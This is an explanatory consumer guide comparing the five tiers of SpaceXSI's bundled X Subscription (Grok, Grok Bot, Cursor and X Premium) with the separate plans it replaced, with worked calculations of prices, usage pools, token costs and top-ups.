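# The X Subscription: tiers, prices and how they compare with the plans it replaces

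## The separate subscriptions sold before October 2026

The X Subscription is a single plan that covers the Grok chatbot, the Grok Bot agent service, the Cursor code editor and the paid features of the social network X. SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, offers it in five tiers, from free to $200 a month. New customers have been able to buy it since 12 October 2026, when SpaceXSI published *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026).

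Before October 2026, people bought these products separately, choosing among ten main individual plans under three brand names. Existing subscribers may keep their plans at the old price. Whether a new tier is a bargain depends on what the old plans cost and how much use they allowed.

### Four products, one owner

Grok answers questions in text or speech and makes images and video. It also reads uploaded files and can access a user's email and calendar, according to xAI's documentation (xAI was the company's original name). Grok's paid plans were called SuperGrok.

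Grok Bot is a service for running agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing a program, testing it and fixing what broke. This takes far more computing than a chat reply. Cursor, whose assistant dates from 2023, gives programmers such agents inside a code editor. They can run on the company's own Grok and Composer models, which Cursor calls "Cursor models", or on third-party models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. X Premium is the paid membership of X, formerly Twitter. X uses that name both for the whole range of three plans and for the middle plan.

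These products came from three companies. Musk started xAI in 2023 and merged it with X in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). On 6 July, xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026).

Cursor stayed independent until that summer. According to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), it began working with SpaceXAI on model training in April, SpaceX announced an agreement to buy it two months before closing, and the $60 billion purchase took effect on 14 August. Cursor told customers to expect more capable models at lower cost because SpaceX could supply computing power. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that the statement gave no figures and no product commitment beyond Grok 4.6, a model released that week.

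The company last changed its name in October. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) both attribute the change to President Trump's wish that people say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are therefore names for the same company at different times, and its website is still x.ai.

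### The legacy plans in September 2026

The prices below are US web prices before tax. X charges more in its phone apps because of the app stores' fees. Dsouza's *What Is X/Twitter Premium?* estimates that the middle plan costs around $11 in the apps, instead of $8 on the web.

| Legacy plan | Price | Main contents | Usage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Basic | $3 a month, $32 a year | Post editing, longer posts and videos; no checkmark and no cut in ads | No extra Grok usage |
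| X Premium | $8 a month, $84 a year | Checkmark, about half the ads in the main timelines, creator revenue sharing | Higher Grok limits than a free account |
| X Premium+ | $40 a month, $395 a year | No ads on most of X, largest reply boost, long articles, Radar search | Highest Grok limits of the X plans |
| SuperGrok Lite | $10 a month, $100 a year | Basic images, six-second video at 480p, one agent | Weekly Grok allowance |
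| SuperGrok | $30 a month, $300 a year | Full Grok models, research tools, images and video | Larger weekly allowance |
| SuperGrok Plus | $100 a month, $1,000 a year | SuperGrok with more usage; Grok Bot | Larger again |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 a month, $3,000 a year | The Heavy version of Grok, which sets several agents on one question; Grok Bot | Largest weekly allowance |
| Cursor Pro | $20 a month | Code editor and agents, Cursor models and third-party models | Two monthly pools; third-party pool about $20 |
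| Cursor Pro+ | $60 a month | The same, plus Grok Bot | Two monthly pools; third-party pool about $70 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 a month | The same, plus Grok Bot | Two monthly pools; third-party pool about $400 |

Some of these prices are better sourced than others. X publishes its own three on its help site. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took the prices of SuperGrok ($30) and SuperGrok Heavy ($300) from xAI's price page in July 2025, and Willison (2025) also gives the yearly prices. Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026) lists Lite at $10 and SuperGrok at $30 in March 2026. *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026) gives the $100 price for SuperGrok Plus and the yearly prices of Lite and Plus. Leviim's company sells a browser add-on for Grok, so this is a vendor's account, but Leviim says he took the prices from xAI's own pages.

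Cursor's prices come from a customer who copied them from the company's price page into *Question about First-party models pool limits*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Cursor replied in the thread and did not dispute them. The separate prices of $30 for SuperGrok, $20 for Cursor Pro and $40 for X Premium+ also add up to the $90 total that SpaceXSI gave for the three when it launched the new plan.

Lite and SuperGrok Plus joined the Grok range in 2026. Musk revealed Lite in March by posting a screenshot, without a formal announcement. Besides the short videos, Lite allowed chats twice as long as the free version's (PiunikaWeb, 2026). It was the only paid Grok plan under $30.

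The subscriptions overlapped because the higher X plans and SuperGrok both included Grok. Dsouza lists access to SuperGrok as a feature of X Premium+. Metronome's *xAI* (2026), a pricing profile by a maker of billing software, instead lists priority access to Grok and the then-current Grok 4, and presents SuperGrok as the choice for people who want Grok without X. By either account, someone who had both X Premium+ and SuperGrok was paying twice for much of the same Grok access.

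### How X Premium+ reached $40

X launched Premium+ in October 2023 at $16 a month or $168 a year. At launch, it included everything in X Premium and removed all ads, according to SlashGear's *Twitter Rolls Out Premium+ And Basic Subscription Tiers*.

In December 2024 the monthly price rose to $22 and the yearly price to $229. New subscribers paid the higher price immediately, and existing subscribers paid it from their first bill on or after 20 January 2025. X gave three reasons for the increase, according to Android Authority's *Your X subscription just went up...by a lot!* It said the plan was now completely free of ads and had gained features, including priority support, the Radar search tool and higher limits on Grok. It also said the fee now helped pay creators based on the value they brought to X rather than the ads shown beside their posts.

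The first reason is the weakest, because SlashGear had described the plan as free of all ads a year earlier. X now tells subscribers that most areas are ad-free and that they may occasionally see sponsored content, so "completely" does not fit either.

The second increase was much larger. Metronome dates it to February 2025, when X Premium+ went from $22 to $40 a month, an 82 percent increase about two months after the first. Grok 3 was released the same month. Metronome gives no reason from X for the increase, but the timing fits a plan that was turning into an AI subscription, and higher Grok limits had already been part of the justification for the $22 price. The monthly price of Premium+ rose to two and a half times its original level in about sixteen months, while X Premium stayed at $8. Subscribers who wanted only an ad-free timeline also had to pay for the Grok usage.

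### How the old limits worked

Until June 2026 each part of Grok had its own daily limit, so a subscriber who had used up the day's images couldn't use leftover chat allowance to make more. xAI then moved paid users to one weekly allowance, which they could divide as they liked among chat, voice, images and video, and coding.

xAI's *FAQ* sets out the accounting. Each action draws on the allowance according to the computing it needs, so a chat message costs little while a high-quality video or a long coding job costs far more. Subscribers saw the result as a percentage used, with a breakdown by product and the time of the next reset. A percentage is enough for pacing oneself through a week, but it does not tell a buyer how many videos $30 will get.

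When subscribers used up their allowance, the paid features paused until the reset, but they could still use Grok within the free limits on chat and voice. They could also buy extra credits on the web, starting at $5, which lasted a year. xAI charged for these at its standard rates and acknowledged that an action cost more with credits than from the allowance, so regular heavy users were better off upgrading to a higher plan. A separate cap on 720p videos remained after the change, and once subscribers reached their plan's limit, further videos dropped to 480p.

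Cursor gave subscribers two monthly pools of usage, one for Cursor models and one for third-party models. It deducted third-party use at the prices the models' makers charge, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. Both pools reset with each billing cycle, and unused usage did not carry over. A subscriber who used up either pool could turn on pay-as-you-go charges or upgrade.

The third-party pool was a sum of money, so how much use it covered depended on model prices. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often just part of a word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The API list price is the public per-token price for using a model through its programming interface. In July 2025, Willison gave the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those rates, a request in which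 the model reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 5,000 costs 37.5 cents, before any discount for text it has already processed. Twenty dollars pays for 53 such requests. An agent can make many of them in one task, so a programmer who relied on Claude could use up the month's pool on Cursor Pro in a few days.

Cursor began measuring included usage in dollars when it changed its pricing in June 2025, promising Pro subscribers $20 of usage of third-party models a month (Cursor, 2025). By the summer of 2026, its price page listed $20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Ultra. That was $1 of usage for each dollar of the subscription price on Pro, about $1.17 on Pro+ and $2 on Ultra. A programmer who used the whole allowance therefore received usage worth at least the subscription price, not counting any use of Cursor's own models.

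The amounts in the table are from the summer, and Cursor was less firmly committed to them by September than in July. On 24 August it removed the words "at least $20" from its documentation and began describing the pool simply as included, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), part of a site that logs changes to companies' web pages.

Cursor never published a figure for the size of the pool for its own models. A customer who used Composer and Grok every day asked on the forum whether Pro+ or Ultra would include more usage of them, since the price page promised "generous included usage" on all three plans. Cursor answered that the pool did grow with the plan, but that it did not publish by how much. It said it generally presented Ultra as about 20 times Pro in total volume. Ultra's third-party pool is also 20 times the size of Pro's. Cursor advised the customer to watch the counter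 on the dashboard.

In July 2026 Cursor doubled this pool. The pop-up notice in the editor, which advertised "2x included usage", confused people. One Pro+ subscriber wondered whether a $400 allowance had become $800. Cursor explained in *Now Available 2x Included Usage* that the doubling was permanent but applied only to Cursor models, not to Claude, GPT or Gemini. It covered Pro, Pro+, Ultra and self-service team plans on the newer pricing, but not enterprise customers or people on the old request-based plans.

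A separate offer halved the price of Grok 4.5 until 21 July. In another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a customer calculated that doubling the pool and halving the price gave subscribers four times the usage while both lasted. Only the doubling stayed, and because Cursor had not disclosed the original amount, subscribers did not know the size of the doubled pool. The post-launch version of Cursor's *Usage and limits* confirms that legacy plans still have the two monthly pools and that the first now includes Grok 4.7.

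### Who could use Grok Bot

Access to Grok Bot came through the other subscriptions and expanded quickly in August. By the 19th, SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could claim it, and new users could try it through a seven-day trial with a usage credit, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026). At the time, claiming Grok Bot through SuperGrok Heavy could cancel a subscriber's existing paid Cursor Pro or Pro+ plan. Two days later the company published a longer list of eligible plans, which Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) preserves: SuperGrok Plus and Heavy, Cursor Pro+ and Ultra, and Cursor's team seats.

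SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ are missing from that list, so their subscribers may have had to wait for the access they now have. Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*, a help page updated since the October launch, lists all three at the same level of Grok Bot usage. Cursor Pro+ and SuperGrok Plus get the next level, Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy get the highest, and SuperGrok Lite gives no access. For someone who wants Grok Bot and little else, the Cursor plan is the cheapest legacy plan at each level, at $20 against $30 or $40, $60 against $100, and $200 against $300.

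Someone with two subscriptions gets the larger of their two Grok Bot usage allowances, not the sum. Subscribers to SuperGrok or X Premium+ must first link their Grok account to a Cursor account. The link is permanent, so it is worth checking which Cursor account is open before linking. Linking no longer cancels a Cursor plan.

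## What each of the five tiers includes

The five tiers of The X Subscription are Free, Plus, Premium, Super and Ultra. Most features start at Premium, which costs $30 a month. The tiers above it mainly add more AI usage.

### Prices and stated usage

| Tier | Monthly price | Annual price | Stated usage | Monthly price per Plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None | Limited | None |
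| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | $8.00 |
| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | $7.50 |
| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | $6.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | $4.00 |

SpaceXSI's launch announcement, its *Pricing* page and Cursor's *Models & Pricing* list the same monthly prices and multiples, which had not changed by late November 2026. *Models & Pricing* also lists the annual prices.

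The last column divides each monthly price by the tier's usage multiple, which is relative to the Plus allowance, the usage included in the Plus tier. SpaceXSI has not published the size of that allowance, so nobody outside the company can convert "4 times Plus" into a number of messages or hours of agent work, but the multiples still allow a comparison between tiers. Moving from Plus to Premium adds three Plus allowances for $22, or $7.33 each. Moving from Premium to Super adds 11 for $70, or $6.36 each, and moving from Super to Ultra adds 35 for $100, or $2.86 each. The volume discount is therefore small until Ultra, which costs twice as much as Super and includes more than three times the usage.

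Paying annually costs the same as ten monthly payments, which saves $16 on Plus, $60 on Premium, $200 on Super and $400 on Ultra. But payments are final except where the law gives a right to withdraw. According to Leviim, that right lasts 14 days in Europe, seven in Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, and five in Taiwan. It makes sense to pay monthly at first, because a new buyer can't know whether a tier includes enough usage. A month of Premium costs $30, only $5 more than a month's share of the annual price.

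A new subscriber may get that trial month for less. On 25 October, Leviim saw offers on grok.com of half off the first month of Premium, Super and Ultra, which would reduce the price to $15, $50 and $100. SpaceXSI does not list this discount on its price page, but buyers can look for it at checkout.

These prices are in US dollars and exclude tax. With Britain's 20 percent VAT, for example, $30 becomes $36. Leviim notes that the checkout can show local prices, so the dollar table is only a guide for buyers in countries such as Japan. SpaceXSI authorises no resellers and warns that it may suspend accounts that subscribed through one. Plans renew automatically unless the subscriber cancels at least 24 hours before the renewal date.

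### Features by tier

The table below combines SpaceXSI's feature comparison, as Leviim copied it on 25 October, with details from the company's price page and Cursor's documentation.

| Feature | Free | Plus | Premium | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok chat | Limited | Yes | Faster replies | Faster still | Faster still |
| Image generation | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video generation | No | No | Yes | Up to 1080p and 15 seconds | Up to 1080p and 15 seconds |
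| Grok Bot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents in the Cursor editor | Limited | Cursor models, fixed settings | Cursor models, adjustable settings | Same as Premium | Same as Premium |
| Third-party models in Cursor | No | No | Billed separately | Billed separately | Billed separately |
| Cloud agents, code hosting, code review | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priority at peak times | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
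| Earliest access to new products | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Checkmark on X | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ad-free areas of X | None | Some | Most | Most | Most |

Premium adds five of these features, counting adjustable settings, which are restricted on lower tiers. Super adds better video and priority at peak times, and Ultra adds early access.

### Free and Plus

The Free tier offers daily access to Grok, a starter allowance for Cursor's coding agents and an ordinary X account. SpaceXSI calls the usage "limited" and gives no figure. Free users can also try Grok Build, the company's own coding tool, within limits.

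The Plus tier costs $8 a month and adds a shared pool of AI usage that refills every week. It also includes base usage of Grok's voice mode and image generator. On X, subscribers get the checkmark, fewer ads in the timeline, better creator tools and advanced analytics. X Premium used to cost the same but did not include Cursor.

Plus is much more restricted for programmers. Its subscribers can run agents in Cursor only on Composer 2.5 and on versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 of Grok. They cannot change the settings, which Cursor fixes as follows:

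- **Speed:** Fast mode is off. This mode runs the same model on quicker hardware, at up to twice the standard rate.
- **Effort:** The model's reasoning effort stays at medium, so a subscriber cannot ask it to think longer about a hard problem.
- **Context window:** Grok 4.7 can take in 256,000 tokens at once. Developers who pay for the model through its API get 500,000.

These settings should matter little for a short script. They are more limiting when an agent has to trace a fault through a large program. The lack of Fast mode may not be a big drawback, since Fast mode would use up a small allowance sooner.

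Plus also excludes all of Cursor's cloud services and Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose a model for each request. It doesn't allow third-party models such as Claude or GPT, even if subscribers enter their own API key, a code that would let them pay the model's maker directly.

The FAQ on SpaceXSI's price page is misleading about third-party models. The company writes that they "remain available in Cursor at API list prices" on its self-serve plans, without mentioning that Plus is an exception. Cursor's *Pricing* states in the corresponding answer that Plus includes only Grok models. Cursor's help page, *Pricing and plans*, and the launch announcement also reserve third-party models for Premium and above. Plus is therefore unsuitable for anyone who wants to use Claude or GPT in Cursor.

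Cursor's price page has a short note saying "Grok models only" for Plus, which would exclude Composer 2.5, a Cursor model that both the documentation and the help page include in that tier. The documentation is probably right, since it lists each model and setting.

Making videos requires the $30 Premium tier, according to the best evidence available. That evidence is the detailed comparison that Leviim copied, which has separate rows for images and video and shows only images on Plus. SpaceXSI's descriptions are less clear. They list Imagine, Grok's image and video generator, under Plus, and making "stunning AI images & videos" under Premium, which could mean either that video starts at Premium or that it gets better there. The old SuperGrok Lite plan included short, low-resolution videos for $10.

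Every paid tier also lists access to the Grok API, but this adds little to the plan's value because SpaceXSI bills API use separately at its standard rates instead of deducting it from the weekly pool. Leviim describes the API as a pay-per-use service with no subscription of its own.

### Premium

The Premium tier costs $22 a month more than Plus and adds features in all three parts of the bundle.

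In Grok, subscribers get faster chat replies, video generation and Grok Bot. New customers have no cheaper way to get Grok Bot, although people with a legacy Cursor Pro plan can use it for $20.

SpaceXSI also lists "latest Grok models" as a benefit that begins with Premium. According to Cursor's documentation, though, Plus subscribers can already use Grok 4.7 in Cursor. That model, released on 21 September, was the newest when the plan launched. The benefit may refer to the Grok apps instead. Leviim reports that the Expert and Heavy settings in the apps both run Grok 4.7, but SpaceXSI does not list which models each tier can use there. A buyer who wants a particular model in chat may want to check that it is available before paying for a year.

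In Cursor, Premium removes the fixed settings and adds the services that Plus lacks. Cloud agents work on remote computers, so a task can continue after the programmer closes the laptop. Automations start agents without someone typing a request each time. Origin stores a project's code, and Bugbot reviews changes to it. Subscribers can also choose third-party models, but the $30 price includes no usage of them, so subscribers pay the API list price with prepaid credit. Cursor Pro included about $20 of third-party usage in its $20 price.

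On X, Premium includes all the benefits of the old X Premium+ plan, such as fewer ads, a stronger boost for the subscriber's replies and a preferred username. These benefits account for $40 of SpaceXSI's $90 total.

Premium includes four times the usage of Plus, but it also adds several features that can use up the allowance quickly. Cloud agents and Grok Bot draw on the same weekly pool as chat. The increase is large for subscribers who mostly chat, but the weekly allowance may still be the first limit reached by those who run agents all day.

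### Super and Ultra

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI said Super and Ultra both include "all of the above features", with 15 times the usage of Plus on Super and 50 times on Ultra. On its price page, the company says Super subscribers can make 15-second videos at 1080p, get "lightning-fast replies", and have priority when many people are using the service. Cursor lists only the peak-time priority as new on Super, presumably because the other benefits belong to Grok.

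The speed and priority benefits are hard to value because SpaceXSI gives no figures for them. The video benefit is easier to value. Leviim gives the API rate for the standard video model as 25 cents a second at 1080p, so a 15-second clip costs $3.75, and the $70 difference between Premium and Super would pay for 18 clips. Someone who needs a few high-resolution videos a month and is comfortable using the API would do better to stay on Premium and buy them separately. Super makes more sense for someone who also needs the extra usage.

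Ultra's main attraction is its 50-fold allowance. Cursor also lists the earliest access to new products and models, but doesn't say how much earlier than on the other tiers. Leviim found that the company's subscription documentation also lists "most powerful Chat models" for Ultra. This could refer to the Heavy setting, which used to require the $300 SuperGrok Heavy plan. SpaceXSI does not name the models, so people who want Ultra for Heavy should confirm that it is included before they subscribe.

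Neither tier changes how subscribers pay for third-party models. A programmer who works almost entirely with Claude pays the same list price for it on Premium as on Ultra, and would get little from the larger pool.

### Advertising and X Money

The tiers differ in X features as well as access to AI, although Hutchinson (2026), in *X launches unified subscription packages*, reported that the new packages include all current X Premium features. Free users get an ordinary account, Plus subscribers get the checkmark and some of the ad reduction, and the full X Premium+ benefits begin with the Premium tier. Subscribers have to connect a personal X account to receive these benefits. According to Leviim, they cannot connect an organisation's account or one affiliated with an organisation.

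SpaceXSI has made two different promises about ads. At launch, it said that higher tiers remove ads from the timeline "entirely". On its price page, it promises ad-free scrolling on "some surfaces" for Plus and "most surfaces" from Premium upward. Both could be true if the main timeline has no ads but other parts of X do. However, X had already told Premium+ subscribers that they might occasionally see sponsored content, so it is safer to expect few ads than none. The wording is the same for Premium, Super and Ultra, so the two higher tiers don't promise fewer ads than Premium.

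Paid tiers also come with better terms on X Money, a payment account with a Visa debit card. Cross River Bank provides its banking services. SpaceXSI advertises 6 percent annual interest and 3 percent cashback on both Plus and Premium. Premium subscribers don't need direct deposit to earn that interest rate, but Plus subscribers do, which usually means having their wages paid into the account.

When X Money launched in July, it was open only to paying X members who had an invitation, according to AP's *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026). Customers had to deposit at least $1,000 to earn the interest, and the cashback applied only to eligible purchases. AP calculated that a $1,600 deposit would earn enough to cover an $8 monthly membership. At the same rate, covering the $30 tier would take $6,000.

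These figures assume that the money would otherwise earn nothing. If a savings account elsewhere paid 4 percent, X Money would add only two percentage points, and a Plus subscriber would need $4,800 on deposit for the extra interest to cover the $96 a year that Plus costs when paid monthly. For people with savings to move, the interest can offset part of the subscription price. The interest is a poor reason to choose Premium over Plus, because the rate is the same and only the direct deposit condition changes.

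### Which tier the company recommends

SpaceXSI recommends Plus for "social creators with limited AI usage", Premium for new AI users, Super for people who use agents every day, and Ultra for power users. Cursor describes the Ultra customer as someone running several agents or automations.

Plus suits someone who posts on X, wants the checkmark and uses Grok for chat and pictures. It can also suit a beginner who wants to try coding with the company's own models and does not mind the fixed settings.

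The advice to new users is less convincing. Someone who has never used an AI system doesn't know whether they need Grok Bot, cloud agents or video, and the Free tier lets them try chat and a little coding first. Leviim suggests starting there and upgrading only after hitting a specific limit. His company's add-on works with every Grok plan, including Free, so he has less reason than SpaceXSI to steer people toward a paid tier.

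People who know they want video, Grok Bot or third-party models in Cursor can go straight to Premium. They have a reason to upgrade to Super if they regularly run out of usage before the weekly refill, which they can check in their account settings. If they usually have some left, they would be paying $70 more a month for sharper video, quicker replies and priority at busy times.

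## How usage is counted and what extra usage costs

Each paid tier includes a weekly pool of usage that covers both Grok and Cursor. Some activities use it up far faster than others, so how long it lasts depends on both the tier and what the subscriber does. When it runs out, subscribers can wait for the next refill, move to a higher tier or pay for more with prepaid credit.

### What draws on the weekly pool

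According to SpaceXSI, chat, voice, Grok Bot and the Imagine image and video generator all use the weekly pool, both in the Grok apps and in the Grok tab on X. Cursor agents use the same pool when they run on Cursor models, whether in the editor, from the command line or on remote computers. Making videos in Grok therefore leaves less for coding with those agents that week.

The pool does not cover the Grok API or third-party models, which SpaceXSI bills separately.

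Subscribers on Premium and above can use their own API key for a third-party model. They then pay the model's maker, and Cursor deducts nothing from their pool or credit. The rate is the same list price Cursor charges, but they avoid paying in advance for credit that might expire.

Subscribers can use a third-party model without paying extra only through Cursor's Auto setting, which draws on the weekly pool whichever model it picks. They can't choose a particular model.

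An agent sometimes passes part of its work to another agent, called a subagent, which may run on a third-party model while the menu still shows Auto, Grok or Composer. Cursor charges for that part at the third-party model's list price. This could use up credit that someone bought for occasional work with Claude, so it's worth checking what the credit paid for.

### Token rates and the price of an agent task

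Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists a price per million tokens for every model, including Cursor's own. For Cursor models, these are the prices of extra usage after the weekly pool runs out. They also indicate how quickly each model uses up the pool, because included and extra usage have the same rates, according to Cursor's *Usage-based charges*.

Cursor had explained its older pool in the same way. In *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Epsilon123 asked whether Grok 4.5 used up the pool faster than Composer 2.5. Cursor answered that it usually did, because Grok cost more per token. The pool therefore works much like a sum of money that subscribers spend at list prices, except that they don't know how large it is.

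New input, cached input and output each have their own price. New input is text that the model reads for the first time. Cached input, which is discounted, is text that the model has already processed and reads again. Output is what the model writes.

Agents read a lot of cached input. An agent fixing a bug may make 40 requests to the model, and each time the model rereads the instructions, the code and the record of earlier steps. Suppose the model reads 100,000 tokens of new input in total, rereads an average of 50,000 cached tokens per request (2 million across all 40), and writes 20,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the cost of this task on each model.

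| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $1.60 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $1.32 |
| Grok 4.7 Fast | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 | $2.64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00, or $5.00 to store it for reuse | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.30 |
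| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00, or $5.00 to store it for reuse | $0.40 | $20.00 | $1.70 |

The costs for Claude and GPT assume that all new input is stored for reuse and billed at the higher rate. Cursor had not changed the rates for its own models by late November. Cursor marked the GPT-5.6 Sol price as a promotion ending on 21 November, so buyers should check the current price.

On Grok 4.7, the example task costs 20 cents for new input, $1.00 for cached input and 12 cents for output, for a total of $1.32. On Claude Opus 5.5, it costs 50 cents, 40 cents and 40 cents, for a total of $1.30. Claude's rates for new input and output are at least twice Grok's, but its rate for cached input is less than half of Grok's. With the other amounts unchanged, Grok 4.7 is cheaper up to about 1.9 million cached tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper beyond that.

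These totals assume that every model needs the same number of tokens. But a model that solves the problem in fewer steps uses fewer tokens, and different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. A programmer has to try each model to find out which is cheaper for a particular kind of work.

While the weekly pool lasts, a Premium subscriber pays nothing extra for the Grok task and $1.30 for the Claude task. Five such Claude tasks a day for 20 working days would add $130 to a $30 subscription. After the pool runs out, the subscriber pays for both tasks, and Grok has no clear price advantage. Gemini 4 Argon would do the example task for less than half the price of Grok 4.7, and standard Composer 2.5 would cost even less.

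Fast mode doubles the cost of the task on Grok 4.7 and more than triples it on Composer 2.5. Cursor described the Fast version of Composer 2.5 as the default in its reply to Epsilon123. If it still is, someone who switches from Grok to Composer to save usage will use up the pool faster than before unless they turn Fast mode off.

Long conversations can raise the price too. Grok 4.7 costs twice the standard rate when a request contains more than 256,000 input tokens, and three times if Fast mode is also on. According to Leviim, the higher rate on the API applies to the whole request, although the threshold there is 200,000 tokens. If Cursor bills the same way, rereading 250,000 cached tokens costs 12.5 cents and rereading 260,000 costs 26 cents. An agent may reread the conversation dozens of times in one job, so starting a new conversation for each job can save a lot of usage.

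SpaceXSI says only that usage costs vary by product, so it is harder to tell how much images, video and voice take from the pool. The API prices that Leviim lists give a rough idea: 4 to 8 cents for an image from the newest image model, 14 cents a second for standard video at 720p, and 8 cents a minute for spoken conversation. At those prices, a ten-second clip costs $1.40, slightly more than the example agent task on Grok 4.7. A chat exchange in which Grok 4.7 reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost about 0.7 cents, so the agent task uses about as much as 190 such exchanges.

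### When the pool refills and what happens when it runs out

The pool refills once a week, and unused usage does not carry over. The Usage page of the Grok dashboard shows subscribers the next reset date and how much they have used. Cursor's settings also show their remaining usage.

SpaceXSI presents the weekly refill as protection against using up a month's allowance in one heavy day, but it works less well for people who use AI in bursts. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so a freelancer who codes intensively for one week each month can use only about 23 percent of the month's allowance and loses the rest. Cursor's former monthly pools let subscribers use their full allowance in one week.

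When the pool runs out, the Cursor editor shows a notice. Cursor promises not to reduce the quality or speed of requests at that point. The promise may not cover video, because in October Leviim still mentioned the SuperGrok plans' fallback from 720p to 480p.

Leviim also expects subscribers to keep the free limits on chat and voice after their pool runs out. Leviim bases this on xAI's FAQ for the SuperGrok plans, last updated in July, but SpaceXSI's price page for the new tiers doesn't repeat it. Anyone who relies on Grok every day should keep a little credit in reserve or be prepared for a gap in access.

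Waiting for the reset costs nothing and is the obvious choice when it is a day away. Upgrading provides a larger pool of usage every week, but top-ups are better for an occasional busy week, since the subscriber pays only for the extra usage.

### Top-ups and spending caps

A top-up adds prepaid credit to the account. The credit pays for third-party models from the first request, and for Cursor models only after the weekly pool is empty. It does not reset each week, but it expires 365 days after purchase, so small top-ups are better for people who rarely need extra usage.

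Subscribers can buy credit manually on the billing page of the Grok dashboard. They can also turn on Auto Top-up, which is off by default. They choose a minimum balance and an amount to add, and Cursor charges their saved payment method for that amount whenever the balance falls below the minimum. These charges are invoiced separately from the subscription.

Auto Top-up prevents an agent from stopping halfway through a long job, but it also lets the agent keep spending money unattended. Subscribers can cap their paid extra usage with the monthly additional usage limit. When they reach it, extra usage pauses until the next month or until they raise the limit, even if they still have credit.

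The cap applies to the credit subscribers use, so they may buy more credit than the cap. Someone with a $50 cap could pay for $60 of credit during the month and have $10 left at the end. Cursor warns that usage can briefly exceed the cap because the system takes a moment to react. On legacy plans, Cursor gives a temporary credit for such an overrun, but it doesn't mention one for The X Subscription.

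Cursor charges for extra usage in advance, either when the subscriber buys credit or when an automatic top-up runs. With Auto Top-up off, the most a subscriber can lose to a runaway agent is the credit already in the account.

Individual subscribers pay the listed token rates without a markup, but team plans add a surcharge for many third-party models. Cursor also charges 10 percent more for eligible models when a customer asks it to keep data in a particular region.

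### Usage per dollar

At monthly prices, a dollar buys 0.125 of a Plus allowance on the Plus tier, 0.133 on Premium, 0.15 on Super and 0.25 on Ultra. Each extra dollar paid to move from Premium to Super buys 0.157 of a Plus allowance, and each extra dollar paid to move from Super to Ultra buys 0.35. Annual billing raises the usage per dollar on all four tiers by a fifth.

These figures assume that the subscriber uses the whole pool. An Ultra subscriber has to use at least 30 Plus allowances a week, or 60 percent of the pool, to get as much per dollar as a Super subscriber who uses everything. Super's discount over Premium is small, so a Super subscriber has to use about 89 percent of the pool to get as much per dollar as a Premium subscriber who uses everything.

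Subscribers can also use the multiples to predict how a different tier would suit them. A full Premium pool equals about 27 percent of a Super pool or 8 percent of an Ultra pool. If a Premium subscriber runs out after four days of steady use, a full week at the same pace would take seven Plus allowances, which is less than half of a Super pool and 14 percent of an Ultra pool. Super would be enough, and Ultra would cost another $100 for usage this person doesn't need.

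The same calculation shows when a lower tier is enough. A Super subscriber who never uses more than a quarter of the pool could move to Premium without running out, and an Ultra subscriber who stays below 30 percent could move to Super. Both percentages apply to the subscriber's busiest week, since unused allowance from a quiet week doesn't carry over.

A Premium subscriber who spends less than $70 a month on extra usage of Cursor models saves money by buying top-ups instead of upgrading to Super. Above $70, Super is cheaper as long as its larger pool covers the extra usage. The threshold is $22 for moving from Plus to Premium and $100 for moving from Super to Ultra. Spending on third-party models doesn't count toward these thresholds, since those models cost the same on every tier that offers them.

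### The unpublished size of the Plus allowance

A new buyer can't use the ratios to determine how much work a tier will cover, because the size of the Plus allowance isn't published. The only way to find out is to subscribe for a month and watch the dashboard.

A programmer can estimate the pool's value in dollars by running a few agent tasks, noting how much the usage percentage changes, and dividing the tasks' cost at list rates by that percentage. As a hypothetical example, if the $1.32 task on Grok 4.7 used 3 percent of a Premium pool, the whole pool would be worth $44 a week and the Plus allowance $11. A longer test gives a better estimate, and Grok Bot should be idle during the test because it draws on the same pool.

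This method requires token counts. At the end of July, Cursor replaced the dollar amounts shown for included usage on its legacy individual plans with token counts. Bingojr (2026), in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*, called the new display "completely useless" for tracking daily spending. Kevin Neilson of Cursor replied that the change was deliberate, because the dollar amounts were often higher than the price of the plan and this had confused people.

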